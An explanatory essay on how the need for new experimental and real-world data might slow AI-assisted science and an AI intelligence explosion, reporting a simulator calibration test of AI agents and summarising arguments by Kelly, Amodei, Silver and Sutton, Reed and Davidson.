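In some tasks, the simulator leaves out important physics, and nobody tells the agent. For example, the plate may have a glued joint inside or conduct heat better as it warms up. The fit can still look almost perfect. An honest and competent agent's ranges should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The table shows how often they did in these tasks.

| Model | Default setting | Highest reasoning setting |
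|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 17% |

Fable and Astra succeeded because their estimates were much closer to the truth, not because they gave wider ranges. Their estimates were closer mainly because they designed experiments in which the flawed simulator was accurate. Suppose a material's conductivity rises by 1% for every degree of warming, but the simulator assumes it is constant. An experiment that warms the material by 30 degrees will give a conductivity about 30% too high, while one that warms it by 2 degrees will be only about 2% off. The smaller warming gives a weaker signal, but if the thermometer is accurate to 0.05 degrees, the signal is still 40 times the thermometer's error.

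In one such task, the true conductivity was 0.70. Opus ran only experiments with strong heating and reported a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra also ran experiments with gentle heating and reported 0.68 to 0.72. Opus could have reached 0.71 from the data it already had by taking two of its fits, made at different strengths of heating, and extending the trend back to no heating.

When Weston and colleagues told the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges to allow for a faulty simulator, nothing improved. Describing Astra's strategy to the models brought their estimates closer to the truth, but they also narrowed their ranges, which therefore missed the true values about as often as before. More reasoning helped these models, but it didn't make them design experiments as Astra does. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus rarely used gentle heating and mostly got better at deciding which of its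 results to trust.

In every task with missing physics, Astra and the Claude 5.5 models predicted a further measurement to within their stated range, even when they had the material's properties badly wrong. Similarly, people can predict planets' orbits without knowing the law of gravity. A laboratory that judged its AI only by such predictions wouldn't notice that the properties it recorded were false.

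The plates in this test were simulated, so the agents never had to deal with a loose thermometer or a contaminated sample. Still, the results suggest that by late 2026 the best models could choose informative experiments in a well-understood setting, while cheaper models often could not without much longer reasoning. ARIA's worlds, where the rules were unknown, were harder for the models tested.

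### Delays that remain

Even perfectly chosen experiments take time. Many human cell lines divide about once a day, so a population takes about ten days to grow a thousandfold. Petrichor promises results only "as quickly as the biology allows". When each result determines the next experiment, the total delay is the sum of these waits.

Chemists can often work faster, but the ingredients of a ceramic may need hours in a furnace to react. Adding furnaces lets a laboratory make more compounds each day, though each reaction still takes as long.

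Physicists may have to build an instrument before they can collect new data. AI can help design CERN's next collider, but construction crews still have to build it. In dark matter searches, collecting the data also takes a long time because the events are so rare. The LZ detector ran for 220 days to collect the data that contained its one unexplained recoil, so doubling the data would require another 220 days or a bigger detector.

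Clinical trials have some of the longest unavoidable waits. If one of eight drugs improves five-year survival and researchers test them one at a time, finding it will take an average of 4.5 trials, or 22.5 years. An AI that picked the right drug first would cut this to five years. Testing all eight at once would also take five years, but with eight times as many patients. No choice of drug can bring the wait below five years if the trial measures five-year survival.

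Doctors can sometimes use an earlier sign, such as whether a tumour has shrunk after three months, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. It took earlier trials that followed patients for years to show that such a sign is reliable, and an AI could learn the connection from those records. But a drug that works in a new way may shrink tumours without helping patients live longer, and the old records can't show whether that will happen.

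## How much the need for new data would slow AI progress

A five-year wait in a clinical trial delays a new drug, but it needn't delay AI development. AI companies already use AI to help build their next models. If AI systems could do all of this work, each generation might build a better one faster than the last did. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that some people expect AI to begin transforming the world within months of that point. Others think a lack of data will stretch the process to five years, 20 years or longer.

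### Thinking and waiting

*Thinkism* (2008), an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium, makes an early case for a long delay. Thinkism is Kelly's name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem just by thinking about it. Kelly expected machines to become smarter than people, perhaps well before 2045, but predicted that not much would happen the next day. He argued that no mind could work out how cells age by reading the existing literature, because the literature lacks the necessary data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Simulations run faster than living cells, but scientists have to check the results against real cells.

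Kelly seems to have underestimated how much unused information archives contain. He wrote that even physicists 1,000 times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider, but Claude has since made what was probably a new measurement from the records of a collider that closed in 2000. His claim about cells was better supported, since models still predict poorly how cells respond to most gene changes.

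Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else is in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. He says intelligence can be limited by a lack of data, the speed of the outside world, and laws and customs that people won't or shouldn't break. Some systems are also too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.

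Amodei guesses that AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, which would direct laboratories as well as analyse data. His main evidence is that a few discoveries, mostly of new tools, drive much of biology, and that scientists could often have made them earlier. For example, the gene-editing method CRISPR is based on a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s. They already had the observation they needed, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use the system to edit genes.

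He is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments have to follow others and scientists have to repeat some steps to learn what they can't deduce. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a ten-year project is 70% thinking and 30% waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes s times faster and the waiting shrinks by a factor of w, the project takes

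7/s + 3/w years

| Thinking | Waiting | Length of project |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 10 years |
| 10 times faster | Unchanged | 3.7 years |
| 100 times faster | Unchanged | 3.1 years |
| Instant | Unchanged | 3 years |
| 100 times faster | Halved | 1.6 years |
| 100 times faster | Cut to a tenth | 4.4 months |

Once thinking is ten times faster, another tenfold speedup saves less than eight months, while halving the three years of waiting for experiments saves 18 months. A very intelligent system would therefore help most by reducing the waiting, for instance by choosing better experiments or running several at once. It would have to cut the waiting to about 11 months to finish the project ten times sooner, as Amodei expects for biology, and to 11 days to finish 100 times sooner.

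The result also depends heavily on the 30% figure. If waiting took up 90% of the project, even instant thinking would shorten it only from ten years to nine.

Amodei gives reasons to think people could greatly shorten the wait. Many discoveries don't depend on each other, so laboratories could pursue them in parallel. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, which makes their benefits hard to measure, and regulators approved the very effective mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. But those trials could count infections within months because the disease was spreading fast. A trial of a drug against ageing can't produce results that quickly, and Amodei says researchers would first need reliable early signs that people are ageing more slowly.

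### Learning from experience

Kelly and Amodei write mainly about how fast AI could advance other sciences. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) focuses more on how AI itself learns. David Silver played a central role in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. Existing records also can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered.

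Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn continually, over months or years, from the results of their own actions. The rewards should measure consequences, such as a student's exam results, instead of an expert's opinion of the lesson. An expert who judges a plan before anyone tries it may reject a strategy better than any they know. Silver and Sutton add that a model trained on human reasoning inherits the mistakes in that reasoning. Three hundred years ago, such a model would have reasoned in terms of Newton's mechanics and needed experiments to get beyond it.

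Learning from new interaction can be fast. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. A learner has to wait only when its rewards come from something slow, such as a patient's recovery. Silver and Sutton suggest that this wait could be "a natural brake" on AI self-improvement, but they still think today's technology is already a sufficient foundation for systems that surpass people in many fields.

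Both have since founded companies to pursue this approach. Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*), which is reportedly worth $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed.

In the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls relying on machine-generated training data "a big mistake". He and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any mind or simulator, so a simulator always leaves out things that turn out to matter. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Experts would have to work out what training data to generate for it, unless it could learn from experience by flying.

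The interviewer objected that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it. This is a good argument that a simulator needs data from the real world, but it also implies that a corrected simulator can provide most of the training. AIs doing the engineers' work might make the corrections faster than people do, as long as they keep getting results from the road.

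### Jobs that leave no usable records

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance group GovAI, applies a similar argument to ordinary jobs. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself alone in a data centre to get better at tests without getting much better at the jobs those tests are supposed to represent.

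The internet contains plenty of writing about most jobs but few records of people doing them. Software is an exception, because a programmer's code is the work itself. Reed compares training AI for other jobs on writing about them to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that getting AI coding to its current level without the internet would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other jobs are now in the position coding would have been in.

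Better sample efficiency helps only if there is some data to learn from, and most jobs have at least a little, because written descriptions of the work are useful. The AI agents that beat Minecraft presumably took much of their plan from written guides, but still needed 27 hours and 605 deaths to carry it out. That supports Reed's distinction between describing a task and doing it, but it also suggests that a capable model may need a day of practice instead of years. The agents could fail that often only because dying in Minecraft does no real harm, and an AI learning to run a company couldn't repeatedly bankrupt it.

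Reed doubts that simulated practice can fill the gap. On SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An AI in a data centre would have only such graders to check whether its successor had improved. Some information also doesn't exist until somebody acts. Nobody can look up how many people will buy a new product at a given price, because customers may not know until they see the product.

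The way AI companies currently add skills to models fits this view. Reed describes how an engineer at Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI companies, spends about a week fixing a single observed weakness in a model. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs does similar work, told Transformer that the supply of top experts limits how quickly it can build these environments.

Reed also wrote in May 2026 that he had seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning gives models broad abilities. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, which is some evidence of a broad ability to learn, at least in games.

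### AI research runs on computers

AI research avoids many of these problems. Researchers test a new training method by training a model with it and measuring the result, all on computers. They don't have to wait for cells to grow, and the software can record every failed attempt. Reed accepts that AI companies have good data on coding, because they use their own products to write code.

How long researchers in this field wait for results depends mainly on the size of the models. Ten consecutive experiments like the 28-hour training runs in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* would take 12 days on one processor. Ten like Trinity Large's 33-day run would take 11 months, however fast the researchers could think. The delay therefore depends heavily on whether results from small models hold for large ones.

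*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, calls the need for computing power one of the strongest objections to rapid self-improvement. In a later rough estimate, Forethought's Tom Davidson assumes that progress in AI software depends about equally on intellectual work and computing power. Ten times as much intellectual work with the same chips would then make progress about 3.2 times (10^0.5) as fast. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts the share of computing power at about two-thirds, which would reduce the factor to about 2.2 (10^(1/3)). It also puts the effective returns to AI research below 1, which would mean that progress slows down without more chips, whereas above 1 it would keep accelerating.

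It is unclear how much of past software progress came from better methods and how much from better data. The same work proposes experiments to separate the two. If most of the progress came from human experts writing better examples, faster AI researchers couldn't simply continue the trend.

The AI researcher Herbie Bradley argues against assuming that AI can improve inside a company without the rest of the world, while another researcher, David Rein, holds that existing datasets already suffice. People learn from far less text than models do, which gives Rein's view some support because it shows that a better learner could get much more from the same amount of data. But it doesn't show that existing datasets contain the right data, since even an enormous dataset can contain nothing about how to run a particular factory.

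Reed doesn't think AI research is self-contained either. He told Transformer that the work combines many skills that people learn through experience, including judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and making the chips. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he expects collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. He thinks such setbacks would add up to several years. The chip example is the least relevant to an explosion in software alone, which by definition would use existing chips.

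Research judgement is a more serious problem. Models can learn some of it from records, as Wen and colleagues' system did, but that system was less accurate on unpublished ideas. An AI that changed its own field would constantly face unfamiliar ideas. A reader of Davidson's essay raised this point in Forethought's newsletter and suggested that AI may need to learn as efficiently as people before an intelligence explosion can begin.

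Davidson expects AI research to take off sooner, because AI can make up for poor judgement with greater speed, more copies and constant checking. But he agrees that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. There are vast records of code but few records of researchers deciding what to try next.

### Davidson's four bottlenecks

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson argues in detail that the delay would be small, using Bradley's distinction between the quantity, quality and coverage of data. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 finished spreadsheets by junior financial analysts. Another 1,000 like them would increase the quantity. Spreadsheets by the best analysts would improve the quality, and recordings of an analyst building a spreadsheet step by step would extend the coverage, because finished spreadsheets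 don't show the process.

The first of four bottlenecks Davidson considers is the need for millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. He replies that this assumes today's inefficient training methods. In his scenario, AI systems first become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre, then design a method that learns from as little data as people do, or less. For each job, 1,000 people could then record their screens and surroundings for four months, providing over 300 years of experience.

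That is a lot of experience, but none of it lasts longer than four months. The recordings would show thousands of sales calls but no complete two-year construction project. They might not include the annual accounts, and they wouldn't show whether a decision made in the first month turned out badly in the third year. Companies' existing files could fill some of these gaps, but the AI would have to wait to see other long-term consequences, as a person does.

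Another bottleneck is that AI progress has so far relied on exponential growth in training data. Davidson answers that better software means getting the same performance from less data and computing power, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Entrants in the Slowrun challenge keep finding better methods with the same 100 million tokens, which supports his argument. But some methods show their advantages only in larger models trained on more data. Davidson accepts that this could prevent an explosion, but he counts it as a shortage of computing power.

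Improving the quality of data may also become harder once AI surpasses people. Companies can now pay experts for better examples (OpenAI reportedly hired over 100 former investment bankers at about $150 an hour), but experts cannot demonstrate a skill that nobody has. Davidson replies that an AI can produce examples better than its usual work by thinking for longer, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In mathematics, for example, a proof checker can confirm a proof that no person could have written. It is harder to see how an AI would check a ten-year business strategy.

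The last bottleneck is what Davidson calls a paradigm tax. Language models learned about the transformer, the network design they are built on, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. If an AI invented a replacement, it would start with perhaps a handful of papers, all written by itself. Because it learned inefficiently, it might be worse than human researchers at using its own invention. Davidson thinks it could write varied examples for its successors to learn from, or improve its learning until it no longer needed them. There is little evidence either way, since no AI has yet had to replace the design it is built on. Models can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, which suggests that the disadvantage would be small for simple ideas, but a new way of training AI is more complicated.

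Davidson argues that progress could still accelerate even if these problems slow every step. In his example, AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If a bottleneck makes each step take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

This is correct for a delay that multiplies the length of every step by the same factor, but a fixed delay would have a different effect. The table adds two steps to Davidson's example, each four times as fast as the one before. It compares his bottleneck with a one-month wait in every step, which might be for a training run or a physical test.

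| Step | No bottleneck | Each step 50% longer | One-month wait in each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 1 month | 1.5 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 0.25 months | 0.38 months | 1.25 months |
| 4 | 0.06 months | 0.09 months | 1.06 months |
| Total | 5.3 months | 8 months | 9.3 months |

The totals are similar, but with a fixed wait, no step can take less than a month. In the ten-year project, too, three years of waiting remain after the thinking time has almost vanished. An AI could shorten the wait by training smaller models, and Davidson notes that for an explosion to become very fast, companies would probably have to use less computing power in training. Physical tests are harder to shorten.

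Davidson would be surprised if data bottlenecks made the software explosion take more than twice as long. He then expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year. Reed agrees that superintelligence is possible, and Davidson agrees that AI will need real-world data to learn real-world jobs. They disagree about how much of that data a better learner would need, and about whether an AI company could find such a learner without first deploying AI throughout the economy.

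### Whether an efficient learner would transfer to the physical world

Davidson's scenario depends on a learning method developed on computer tasks also working well on physical ones. He argues that learning methods transfer much better than the networks they produce. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method works for both games. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it now also processes images and sound and controls robots. Davidson suggests that AI researchers could develop a method on coding and mathematics, test it on something as different as accounting software or an online game, and then check it on a few physical tasks.

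These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it will need little data there. AlphaZero had to learn each game from scratch by playing against itself, and a computer could simulate the games perfectly. Efficient learning methods often save data because they have a true assumption about their subject built in, as image networks do, but an assumption that saves data in programming may be useless for folding laundry.

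The human brain is better evidence of transfer, because evolution shaped it for survival and it can also learn string theory. But evolution tested brains in the physical world, and Davidson's argument needs a method that transfers the other way, from abstract subjects to the physical world. He points out that companies have an advantage because they can aim for transfer and measure it, whereas evolution selected brains only for survival.

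Reed asks how an AI in a data centre could tell which of two learning methods is better without trying them on a varied set of real problems. For short tasks, a modest set might be enough. If robots trained with one method succeed 50% of the time and robots trained with another succeed 70% of the time, it would take about 100 attempts with each to tell them apart with 3 sigma confidence. At ten minutes an attempt, ten robots could compare 20 methods in about 33 hours, not counting training. Choosing a method can therefore take far less physical data than teaching robots every task. But those tests wouldn't show how well a method works on tasks that take a year, or in situations the AI company didn't think to include.

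It is less certain that AI researchers would find a method that learns as efficiently as people do. Human learning shows that such efficiency is possible, but not that anyone will achieve it within a year. Davidson is unsure whether training from scratch will reach that level, and he also puts hope in better in-context learning, practice on AI-generated data, and entirely new approaches. The gap in efficiency between AI and people is large, and even an improvement like q0's would close only a small part of it. In-context learning has come further, but frontier models still do badly at many physical tasks.

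Sceptics like to cite self-driving cars as a precedent. Transformer points to a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that safety and practical constraints limited how fast developers could improve the cars, so the work took decades. Davidson can answer that teenagers learn to drive with far less practice, so a better learner wouldn't have needed so many miles of driving.

Even if a self-driving car learned quickly from existing data, its developers would still have to prove that it was safe. If human drivers had a serious crash once every million miles, the car would have to go about three million miles without one before its developers could be 95% confident that it was no worse. That distance doesn't depend on how quickly the car learned. A large fleet could cover it in days, but people would have to accept the risk of putting the cars on the road before they had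 the evidence. A new surgical robot poses the same problem, because each test needs a patient.

### Who would provide the data

Even an AI that learns efficiently needs permission to observe people at work. Many companies' advantage over their competitors lies in what their employees know, and competitors could end up using an AI trained on that knowledge. Suppliers of business AI now attract customers by promising never to train on customers' data. Davidson expects AI companies to offer a very high price for data, or to train a separate AI that only the company supplying the data can use. A separate AI would protect the company's advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than if many companies pooled their data.

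Davidson also describes how bargaining could fail. Suppose three companies that supply sandwich ingredients make $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each if split equally. But if only two sell, profits rise to $5, and the third company can take $4 of that because everyone still depends on it. Each company therefore does better by holding out while the others sell, so they may never reach a deal that would benefit all three.

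Davidson thinks competition would break such a deadlock, since companies would find it hard to refuse once a rival had adopted AI. Reed thinks owners of data have more power than they realise and should use it, and that AI companies may respond by taking over whole industries. Physical Intelligence's customers already upload recordings from their robots to adapt its models, so some companies will share data when they get a useful machine in return. Hospitals, armies and public agencies face less competition and stricter rules, so they could take much longer to agree to share theirs.
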